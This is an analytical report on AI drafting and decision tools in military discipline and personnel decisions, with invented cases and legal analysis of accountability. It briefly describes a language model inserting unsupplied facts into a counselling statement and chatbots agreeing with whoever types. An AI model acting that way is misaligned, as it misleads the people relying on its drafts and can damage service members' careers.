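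Other evidence makes the claim plausible. An Army first sergeant quoted in DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR* said it "would be naive" to think leaders were not already using AI to help write evaluations. An earlier U.S. Marine Corps message, *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities*, gave help with writing awards as an example use of CamoGPT, an Army language model. Writing a counselling statement is a similar task, but a mistake in one can damage a career.

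Semper Admin offers a manual of 100 ready-made prompts for Marine Corps paperwork, on the principle that "The model assists. The Marine decides." Ten of the prompts cover legal and disciplinary work, including preliminary inquiries, counselling statements, separation notices and an "NJP punishment worksheet" (NJP is nonjudicial punishment). The worksheet prompt is the closest thing to a punishment tool in the public record. The worksheet might only record a penalty the commander has already chosen, but if the commander leaves the penalty blank, a language model can easily suggest one.

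The manual claims average time savings of 75% to 82% per document. It estimates that an office handling 20 administrative actions a week would save 8 to 12 hours, and equates this to one administrative post, although 12 hours is less than a third of a 40-hour week. The trial with Colorado unemployment officials found almost no time savings. Marine paperwork may be more repetitive, but a force should time the work, including the checking, before counting on such savings.

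### How a draft can later support a sanction

In the Marine Corps, many counselling statements are "Page 11" entries, named after a page of the service record. According to Semper Admin's *Page 11 Counseling Process*, a leader drafts the entry, discusses it with the Marine, gets the Marine to sign an acknowledgement, and sends the entry to the unit's administrative office for the permanent personnel file. If the Marine gets into trouble again, the entry can help establish a pattern of misconduct. Semper Admin advises leaders that such records support the commander's case for nonjudicial punishment and protect it against an appeal.

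The wording therefore matters long after the conversation. In the following invented example, a sergeant types three notes about a lance corporal and asks a language model for a formal statement.

| Sergeant's note | Model's draft | What a later reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Late on Monday and Thursday | "Has been repeatedly late" | Lateness is a long-standing habit |
| Told him to set two alarms | "Despite previous guidance" | He ignored an earlier warning |
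| Looked tired | "Showed a lack of motivation" | He has a poor attitude |

The first phrase is vague but defensible, while the other two add facts that the sergeant never supplied. A tired lance corporal may sign without objecting because the statement carries no immediate penalty. A year later, an officer considering separation could read the entry as evidence that earlier correction had failed. If that officer uses a language model to summarise the file, the summary may repeat "despite previous guidance" without showing where the phrase came from.

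Reviewers may not know to look for this kind of error because, according to Semper Admin, Marines do not have to label documents that a model helped to write. Keeping the sergeant's original notes with the statement would be a simple safeguard. GenAI.mil already saves users' conversations, so the notes may still exist, but the member or a lawyer would have to know to ask for them.

Another weakness, according to Burke, is that a chatbot receives only one side of a dispute and tends to agree with the person typing. A sergeant who describes an argument with a subordinate will get a statement based on the sergeant's version. A statement the sergeant writes alone has the same problem, but polished official prose can make a one-sided account look as if someone had investigated it.

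Drafting tools should be compared with the paperwork that leaders produce without them, which is often poor. Burke cites a 2015 study in which many Army leaders skipped required counselling sessions and invented dates for them. Burke's own first award in the Army was two years late and had clearly been written for somebody else. A drafting tool could help busy leaders put a problem in writing while there is still time to correct it. Justin Lynch of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that such help could also reduce bias in evaluations, because some leaders write much better than others. For counselling statements, this benefit depends on the model improving the leader's sentences without adding facts.

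### Summarising and screening files

In August 2026 the software company Salesforce announced that the Army's Human Resources Command would use Salesforce's AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The command handles soldiers' assignments, promotions, benefits and records. The Defense Department had approved the agents for Impact Level 5, which DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD* (2026) describes as the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data.

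According to Salesforce's *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce* (2026), the agents will answer routine questions, find relevant policy, summarise case histories and help send each case to the right office. Complex or sensitive matters "can still be routed" to specialists, who keep the authority to decide. The announcement does not specify who will judge whether a matter is complex. If an agent does this, a soldier's unusual request could get a routine answer before a specialist sees it.

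Salesforce expects summaries to spare staff from reading long histories in more than 1,500 cases a day. Skipping the histories saves time, but it also removes a check. Suppose a soldier's file contains a reprimand and, 40 pages later, a decision to withdraw it. A summary that mentions only the reprimand would mislead anyone who did not open the file. The command does not impose minor punishments, but it keeps the records that affect careers afterwards. A safer summary would link each adverse entry to its source and to any later decision about it, much as the court tool in California linked its answers to the case papers.

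The announcement gives no accuracy figures, and its other numbers are projections. Military Times (2026) reported that the agents could save about $6 million a year, but Salesforce's release attributes that saving to the wider case-management platform "before a single Agentforce agent is deployed". The release projects 55 million agent conversations a month, or about six for each of the 9.2 million people the command serves.

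The Army already uses algorithms to help select people for promotion. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* describes a tool, announced in October 2025, that screens enlisted soldiers' files before a promotion board meets. It checks requirements such as schooling and scores written evaluations, and officials can override it. The Army needs further authority from Congress before it can use the tool to select officers.

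An older algorithm chose which officers to invite before a command selection board. One year it left out military intelligence officers because evaluations in some branches used different wording, and staff had to invite more than 30 people it had missed. The newer tool does not consider a soldier's name, branch or rank, but it may still make the same error because the wording of an evaluation can reveal the branch.

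Staff had a good chance of noticing that many officers from one branch were missing. They would be much less likely to notice one sergeant with a low score whose superior writes plainly. Software that searched counselling statements for a "pattern of misconduct" would carry the same risk, because leaders who used a drafting tool might all produce that phrase while others described the same behaviour in ordinary words.

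### VECTOR and other tools that soldiers build

Early in 2026, a message circulated among soldiers about VECTOR, an AI tool that a non-commissioned officer had built on Army Vantage, the service's data analysis platform. According to the message, VECTOR could help leaders write evaluations and use historical promotion board data to show soldiers how they compared with their peers. Within days, the Army suspended it for a "compliance review".

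An Army spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop that VECTOR was not an official product, but denied that it had access to "historic, sensitive data". Asked why the Army had taken it down, the spokesperson only repeated that it was under review. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, later described the suspension as brief and standard practice for new software. Garciga praised VECTOR in DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* as an example of the innovation the Army wanted. These statements don't establish whether the review found a fault or whether the advertisement exaggerated what VECTOR could do.

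If the Army's account is correct, soldiers may have trusted VECTOR's comparisons because they believed the comparisons were based on real board results. A homemade punishment tool could cause the same misunderstanding. If a captain built a chatbot from the disciplinary regulations and described it as "based on Army practice", other commanders could reasonably assume that its suggested penalties reflected past cases, even though it had no data on them.

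Anyone with a military identity card and a certificate in cyber awareness can get basic access to Vantage and create applications. A warrant officer in the 82nd Airborne Division who built tools for tracking personnel and equipment told DefenseScoop, "No one told me I couldn't." Harper reports that Defense Department staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents by April 2026.

Garciga says that technical controls usually catch improper uses. These controls can block access to restricted data, but they are less likely to detect bad advice about a permitted subject. An armed force could require legal review of any shared tool that drafts charges, suggests penalties or ranks people for adverse action, while leaving soldiers free to experiment with tools for scheduling maintenance.

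### What Air Force lawyers have written

DeLaCerda argues that military lawyers cannot rely on a system's approval alone, because an approved system may still fail to protect a client's confidences. Civilian bar authorities commonly advise lawyers to find out how a system stores and reuses their prompts, and to get the client's informed consent before entering confidential details.

DeLaCerda's article predates GenAI.mil and treats the military models of the time as experimental. It suggests that avoiding language models may be the most prudent choice in many cases, but warns that, as the tools improve, lawyers may have to consider whether refusing to use them breaches their duty to represent clients competently.

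A defence lawyer's duty of confidentiality could put the accused at a disadvantage. A commander who uploads a file to GenAI.mil must follow the data rules but owes the accused no such duty. A defence lawyer may have to avoid using the system until it is clear who can see the prompts. The command would then have AI help in drafting its case, while the defence would not. Separate, access-controlled workspaces for defence lawyers would remove much of this imbalance.

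A second article from the Air Force legal corps, Oakley's *How AI Saved JA*, is fiction, written for a contest about the year 2049 as an extract from a future official history. In the story, AI searches the Air Force's disciplinary database for misconduct trends, effective forms of rehabilitation, and racial or gender disparities. Software choosing punishments appears only as an old fear that squadron commanders would end up "asking Alexa" about Article 15. According to a postscript, most of the technology existed by December 2022, but the postscript refers to business and private law firms and does not show that the Air Force used any of it for discipline.

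### Whether service members trust these tools

Some service members distrusted GenAI.mil from the start. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it had been "shoved into our face" without training or any attempt to address concerns. The leader had decided not to use it for the time being. Interviews like this do not show how common such distrust is.

Surveys of users would answer only part of the question. The Marine Corps asked people who tried CamoGPT to complete a short survey on its usefulness, and Kahn and colleagues measured how far West Point cadets followed AI advice about aircraft. Someone who finds a model useful for writing a counselling statement may feel differently about receiving one written with it. Burke expects some subordinates to prefer no feedback to feedback from AI, even if it is correct, because using AI suggests that their leader could not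 spare the time.

Researchers could test this prediction by giving service members the same counselling statement, telling a random half that a sergeant wrote it alone and the other half that the sergeant used a language model, and asking both groups whether it was fair and whether they would contest it. They could run a similar test with military lawyers, asking how closely they would check the statement's facts. If learning that a language model was used made service members much more likely to object but did not make lawyers check more carefully, disclosure would reduce trust without doing much to catch errors.

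## Who answers for a decision made with a tool's help

The officer who signs a notice is legally responsible for it, whoever or whatever drafted it. But that officer may have been unable to see a mistake the software made, and may have no power to correct the software afterwards.

An invented Australian case shows how responsibility for a decision can become unclear. An inquiry finds that an Army sergeant shoved a junior soldier, and the unit treats this as serious misconduct. Under the Defence Force's 2024 directive, the commander must consider issuing a termination notice but does not have to issue one. Army headquarters has given every unit a program that compares a member's file with past cases. For the sergeant's file, it displays "Termination notice strongly recommended". The commander accepts the recommendation, and the program drafts the notice.

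The recommendation has two flaws. The program counted a reprimand that a senior officer had since withdrawn. It also had no access to medical records, so it took no account of the sergeant's diagnosed post-traumatic stress. The notice mentions only the shove, and the sergeant's reply addresses only that. A different officer sees both the program's recommendation and the reply, and ends the sergeant's service. The sergeant asks for a review.

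### What each person knew and controlled

| Person | Knew | Controlled | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The sergeant, the inquiry's findings and the recommendation | Whether to issue the notice | Checking the facts and making the choice |
| Policy owner at headquarters | That notices were optional and the program could not read medical records | The program's rules, wording and release | Making the program follow the policy and warning users about its gaps |
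| Developer | That nobody had tested files with withdrawn reprimands | The code, data and tests | Defects, and telling headquarters what was untested |
| Legal adviser | The draft notice, but not the file behind it | The legal advice | Asking for the evidence before approving the draft |
| Deciding officer | The notice, the recommendation and the reply | Whether the sergeant's service ended | The termination and the reasons for it |
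| Reviewing authority | The papers that the unit supplied | Whether to overturn the termination | Obtaining the program's records and reporting any defect |

Everyone involved has a partial excuse. The commander trusted an official program, headquarters had told users to check the file, and the developer had met the contract. The commander had asked the lawyer only whether the notice was in the right form. The deciding officer assumed that the commander and the lawyer had checked the facts. If the unit leaves the program's recommendation out of the review papers, the reviewing authority may never learn that a program was involved.

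A reviewer who overturns the termination can restore the sergeant's career without deciding whether anyone was careless, and may lack the power to make headquarters fix the program. The program could then go on counting withdrawn reprimands in other units, much as Robodebt continued after individuals had won their cases. *Not a giggling matter*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, questions the assumption that a human checkpoint "launders the automated decision". The sergeant's case passed through at least three human checkpoints before the review, and nobody at any of them looked for the withdrawn reprimand.

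### The legal tests

A court reviewing the termination would mainly ask whether it was lawful, not whether it was the best choice. Australian administrative law has several tests for lawfulness.

| Test | What the law requires | The sergeant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The person who holds the power must make the decision | Probably met, if both officers held the necessary powers and made up their own minds |
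| Fettering discretion | An officer must not treat a policy or recommendation as binding when the law gives a choice | Failed if the commander thought "strongly recommended" meant "required" |
| Acting under dictation | An officer must not simply obey someone else who does not hold the power | Failed if a superior had ordered the commander to accept every recommendation |
| Relevant considerations | An officer must consider everything that the legislation makes mandatory | Uncertain |
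| Procedural fairness | The member must know the important adverse material and have a real chance to answer it | Probably failed, because nobody told the sergeant that the program had counted the reprimand |
| Reasons | Where the law or policy requires reasons, they must explain the actual decision | Doubtful if the officer only copied the program's text |

The uncertainty about relevant considerations arises because the instruction to weigh any mental health condition is in the 2024 directive, which is policy. A court would also ask whether the legislation makes the condition a mandatory consideration. If it does not, the sergeant might have a better chance in an internal review, where the reviewer can directly consider whether the officers followed the directive.

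Fettering and dictation are hard to prove when the officer agrees with the software. A commander who accepted all 40 of the software's recommendations might have treated them as orders, or might have read each file and rightly agreed. A log showing that the commander spent 20 seconds on each file would be much stronger evidence than the rate of agreement.

The member may have trouble getting that log. Canadian courts have already dealt with this problem in immigration cases, where officers process applications with a program called Chinook. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, courts will not set aside a decision because of speculation about the program. The applicant has to show how it affected the case. Boilerplate reasons are not automatically improper, but the court must still be satisfied that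 the officer considered the application.

Yet in *Mehrara v Canada* (2024), a judge refused to treat Chinook's working notes, risk indicators and underlying spreadsheet as part of the official record. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, explains that the material was not relevant to the applicants' challenge. The judge could decide that case because the applicants' evidence did not match the officer's reasons. The sergeant would have a harder case, because the reasons might mention only the shove while the error remained in the program's records. A member could need those records to prove that the program mattered, but be unable to get them without some proof already.

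Letting a program write the reasons carries its own risk. In 2026 a Quebec court quashed an arbitrator's decision because AI had generated significant parts of it. Administrative Law Matters calls this a basic problem of delegation, since the arbitrator, not ChatGPT, had been appointed to decide. That case involved a private arbitration, and a commander who checks a draft before adopting it is in a stronger position. In May 2026 a US federal court ruled on a government body's use of ChatGPT to sort grants. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the court found constitutional problems with how the body had done this.

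### When a computer's letter is a decision

These tests apply only if a decision has been made. The leading Australian case on computer-generated letters is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 a tax officer typed some details into a template, which produced a letter saying the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest.

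The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid the full amount on time. The tax office then said it had never decided whether to waive the interest. In May 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They accepted that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But the officer had never reached a conclusion about waiving the interest, partly because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, sets out the majority's two requirements: a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and an objective sign of that conclusion. The letter met only the second requirement.

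Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter that looked like a decision simply because it did not match their thoughts. On this view, the officer was like someone who dictates a letter, gets back a different one and signs it without checking. Kerr also argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers increasingly do work that once required human thought.

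In the invented case, the commander read the recommendation and chose to follow it, so the notice probably counts as a decision even if the choice was hasty. The result could differ if the commander had chosen a formal warning but a template error had produced a termination notice. Under the majority's approach, the sergeant could argue that nobody had decided to issue that notice.

The same reasoning can also hurt a member. Suppose the program sends the sergeant a letter promising no further action, and the sergeant, relying on it, turns down a civilian job. If the commander had not yet considered the matter, the force could argue that the letter was not a decision and reopen the matter. The majority thought such mismatches would probably be rare and accepted that its general test might not suit every issue. Kerr doubted that they would stay rare, and the spread of AI drafting since 2018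 makes that doubt more persuasive. A force could avoid most of the problem by showing the officer the exact letter before it goes out and requiring the officer to confirm each outcome in it.

### Scores that nobody can inspect

The sergeant might also want to know how the program reached its recommendation. The best-known American ruling on this is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales.

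The judge referred to the score when ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling six years in confinement and five under supervision. He appealed, partly because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. He could see the scores and the answers to 21 questions about his record, such as how often police had arrested him, but not how much each answer counted.

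The court rejected the appeal. It reasoned that Loomis had been able to check the answers and argue that the scores were wrong, and that the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. But it limited how courts in Wisconsin may use COMPAS. Judges may not use risk scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores.

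Reports containing a score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. These warnings give a judge reason to be cautious, but no guidance on how far to discount a particular score.

The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to satisfy after the fact. The judge in Loomis's case cited the risk assessment aloud, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. A commander could sincerely say the same about the decision on the sergeant, but nobody could check whether it was true. The experiments with judges found that scores shift some decisions, usually by a small amount.

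The ruling doesn't bind Australian or military decision-makers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, but such a refusal doesn't endorse the result. Still, the case separates disclosure of a tool's inputs, which would show the sergeant the withdrawn reprimand, from disclosure of its method, which would show how much the reprimand mattered.

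A force could provide the second kind without publishing any code. If it kept the version of the program that the commander used, a reviewer could run the file again without the reprimand. If the recommendation changed from a termination notice to a formal warning, the error affected the advice. If it stayed the same, the sergeant could still complain that the process was unfair, but would have a weaker claim that the error changed the outcome.

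### Whether a recommendation could be unlawful command influence

American law also prohibits unlawful command influence, which is improper pressure, usually from a superior, on how someone handles a military justice case. Article 37 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice bars a superior commander from directing a subordinate to deal with a specific case in a particular way. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which contains the President's rules for applying the Code, requires commanders to use their personal discretion in each case of nonjudicial punishment. It also forbids superiors to issue "guides" suggesting predetermined kinds or amounts of such punishment for classes of minor offences.

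A program from service headquarters that recommends 14 days' extra duties for a missed guard duty looks much like such a guide. Its recommendations would reach every commander in the service just as that commander was deciding a case. The pressure would be greater if superiors could see who rejected the advice, or if a commander's evaluation included "consistency with the tool". The commander's formal freedom to disagree would be a weak defense, because the Manual prohibits suggestions as well as orders.

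There is also a reasonable case for allowing these tools. Superiors may lawfully teach commanders about military justice, and they may reserve certain kinds of cases for themselves. A program that explains the maximum penalty, the right to refuse Article 15 and the deadline for an appeal would do little more than a legal handbook. Even a display of past punishments could support a commander's personal discretion if it showed the full range of punishments and the reasons for them, because a new commander might otherwise know only how the previous one punished people. The President could also change the Manual to permit a tool, just as a change in the law created sentencing parameters for military judges.

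Military appeals courts do not appear to have ruled on such software. Under the Manual's current wording, a service-wide tool that recommended Article 15 punishments would be hard to defend, while a procedural guide would be safe. A tool that displayed past cases would fall between the two, and showing the median punishment prominently would bring it closer to a prohibited suggestion.

An American version of the sergeant's case would raise a different question, because separation is administrative and these rules mainly cover courts-martial and nonjudicial punishment. Service regulations already require commanders to start separation in some situations, and a program could lawfully repeat that requirement. If the regulation left the choice to the commander, a superior who insisted that the commander follow the program could still make the process unfair, but the member would probably have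 to rely on the separation rules instead of Article 37.

### What Australian reforms would change

Australia has one new legal duty about to start and several other measures at earlier stages. None was written with military discipline in mind.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on the sergeant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on drafting legislation | Current version dates from March 2026; not law | Little, because an officer made the decision |
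| Privacy Act transparency duty | Starts on 10 December 2026 | Very probably applies to Defence, but requires only general disclosure |
| Private member's bill | Introduced in September 2026; not law | Could give stronger rights if it passed and covered recommendations |
| Government framework | Planned | Depends on whether it automatically applies to Defence |

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts federal legislation. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) requires express legislative authority for a computer system to make an administrative decision under legislation. Agencies must seek the Attorney-General's Department's advice before asking for authority to automate discretionary decisions, and must name a person with ultimate responsibility. The note does not mention Defence, but it would apply if Defence asked OPC to draft such a law.

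The note's definition of automated decision-making includes programs that only recommend a decision, summarise a file or comment on the law. Its requirement for express authority covers only systems that make the decision themselves. On that reading, Defence could introduce the sergeant's program without new legislation, provided officers really made the decisions. If commanders routinely accepted its recommendations without thinking, the program would in practice be deciding.

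An earlier version, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), suggested that agencies automating discretionary decisions might need procedures setting out when an official "would always make, or not make, a particular decision". White's proposed triggers for termination are procedures of this kind. They would make software easier to write, but they also expose the force to the complaint that it has fettered its discretion. The 2026 version drops the suggestion and keeps the warning that parliamentary committees will look for fettering.

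The new privacy duty covers recommendations more clearly. *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, sets out three conditions. The organisation must have arranged for a program to make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and the program must use that person's personal information.

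A recommendation is "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor in helping a person decide. A spreadsheet that scores people to decide whose call to answer first would qualify, but one that only calculates someone's age would not. The sergeant's program probably meets all three conditions, since termination affects a person's livelihood and reputation. OAIC also gives the example of an employer that lets staff use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments that determine promotions. By analogy, a unit that let leaders draft counselling statements with a language model might have to disclose this if the statements became a key factor in ending careers.

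OAIC's paper does not discuss Defence, but the Privacy Act generally covers Australian government agencies, so the duty very probably applies to Defence's ordinary personnel work. According to *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, a guide by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the duty covers decisions made after it starts, even if they use older information. The duty would therefore still apply to a program that searched ten years of disciplinary records.

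Even so, the duty would not have helped the sergeant much. Defence's privacy policy would have to list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved, but Defence would not have to tell the sergeant that a program had recommended this notice, explain the recommendation or let the sergeant contest it. In a submission described by LSJ, two committees of lawyers argued for more, including timely alerts to people affected by significant decisions. Compliance also needs monitoring, because OAIC reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only 17% disclosed doing so in the information they must publish about their work.

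A private member's bill aims to go further. Introducing it on 7 September 2026, the independent politician Kate Chaney said it would require transparency, human oversight with a power to override high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as one standard for the whole of government. Her earlier policy paper also proposed mandatory rules for departments and agencies (Chaney (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government*). Defence would therefore be covered unless the final law exempted it.

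Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a public register of automated systems, overseen by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. For the sergeant, it would matter most whether the final wording covered programs that only make recommendations. OPAX's legislation-tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no progress after the day Chaney introduced the bill.

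The government is planning its own framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead the work and that the framework would regulate federal agencies. OPC's 2025 note described standard provisions that would apply only when another Act or legislative instrument activated them. If the government keeps that design, the framework would not cover Defence until an Act or instrument activated it for defence legislation.

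The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European force could argue that this exclusion covers a disciplinary tool because discipline keeps the force ready to fight. A service member could reply that ending someone's employment is an ordinary personnel decision, and the Act treats AI used for such decisions as high-risk. The word "exclusively" strengthens the member's argument if the tool is a commercial product that civilian employers also use. If the exclusion applied, the member would have to rely on national law for any right to an explanation.

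### What accountable use would require

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, studied machine learning in military personnel decisions in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023). The study used invented examples from promotion, recruiting, training and retention. None involved discipline, but the study's starting point applies to it: a personnel decision that would be unlawful without machine learning is presumably unlawful with it.

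The first step should be to name who is responsible for a program, because some of the choices in it are matters of policy that no developer should settle alone. Gelder and colleagues point out that a model cannot remove every kind of inequality between groups at once. Suppose two groups each have 100 files. In group A, 20 files justify a termination notice, and in group B, 10 do. A program flags 90% of the files that justify a notice and 10% of the rest.

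| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Total flagged | 26 | 18 |
| Share of flagged files that are wrong | 31% | 50% |

The program has the same error rates for both groups, yet a flag against someone in group B is much more likely to be wrong. Changing the program so that flags are equally likely to be wrong in both groups would make the other error rates unequal. Gelder and colleagues warn that such corrections may be legal only in limited circumstances. A named senior officer should choose which measure to equalise, record why and have the power to suspend the program. The developer should answer to that officer for testing the program.

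The notice to the member should state that a program was used, what it recommended and which facts it relied on. In the invented case, this would probably have allowed the sergeant to point out that the reprimand had been withdrawn. Defence lawyers also need the program's known limitations, its test results, and the chance to have someone rerun the file with a disputed fact changed. If the contractor claims a trade secret or the data include other members' records, an independent expert could rerun the file under a duty of confidentiality.

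The force also needs a permanent record of the program's advice, the version used, and whether the officer followed the advice. Officers should give a short reason whether they accept the advice or depart from it, so that agreeing is not easier. To protect officers who disagree, reviewers outside the chain of command should see individual departures, while the commander's superiors should ordinarily see only totals too large to identify anyone.

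An independent audit can find defects that no single member would notice. The chance that a random sample contains at least one affected notice is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − share of notices affected)^(number checked)

If a defect affects 2% of notices, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one defective notice, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. Auditors would also have to compare the program's facts with the original file to recognise the defect. A small force that issues only a few dozen termination notices a year should check them all.

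None of this helps if officers can't disagree with the tool. In Australia's aged-care system, a mandatory tool has classified older people for funding since November 2025, using information that human assessors collect. Assessors could not override it, even when it placed people whose health had worsened at a lower level of support, iTnews reported. The department received 834 requests for internal review. A military tool should let an officer reject its advice on the same screen, without a superior's permission, and should then draft whatever lawful outcome the officer chooses.

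Gelder and colleagues also recommend introducing new processes gradually, setting up review bodies, and writing documentation that ordinary users can understand. Their checklist begins with whether machine learning is the right tool. In the sergeant's case, a simple list of the matters in the directive might have worked better, because it would have prompted the commander directly about mental health and would not have had a hidden score.

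### Whether software would replace lawyers

Legal advisers could catch many of these errors if they have time and see the evidence. In March 2026 the US Defense Secretary ordered a review of how the military departments divide work between uniformed and civilian lawyers. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support* (2026) gives duplication and a shortage of uniformed lawyers as reasons. It recommends that uniformed lawyers keep military justice, military investigations, personnel law, administrative boards and the correction of records, and that civilian lawyers take subjects such as real estate and most procurement.

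The memorandum does not mention software, so it is not evidence of a plan to automate legal advice. Moving civilian subjects elsewhere could give uniformed lawyers more time for commanders' disciplinary cases. But the memorandum also stresses preparation for large-scale combat, and moving lawyers towards operations could leave units with fewer advisers for routine notices. A commander with a program and no available lawyer would be tempted to treat the program's output as legal advice.

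Software could usefully take over some of a lawyer's preparation, such as finding the current policy, calculating the deadline for a reply, and listing documents missing from the file. A lawyer would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the allegation, whether the process is fair, and whether the commander has misunderstood the choice. A lawyer can also ask why a commander wants to remove one sergeant when others who did the same thing stayed.

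Australian judges follow a similar division. Since March 2026, their conduct guide, as quoted in a speech published by the Administrative Review Tribunal, has barred them from using generative AI for judicial decision-making but allowed supportive uses. The guide does not cover commanders, who usually have far less legal training and may have less help spotting a bad draft.

A program could also replace legal review without anyone ordering it. If a unit sends its lawyer only the notices that the program marks as doubtful, the lawyer never reviews the rest. The program would not have marked the sergeant's file, because it had no record that the reprimand had been withdrawn. The Inspector-General's proposal for mandatory legal review of terminations would prevent this, provided that the lawyer receives the original file as well as the program's summary.
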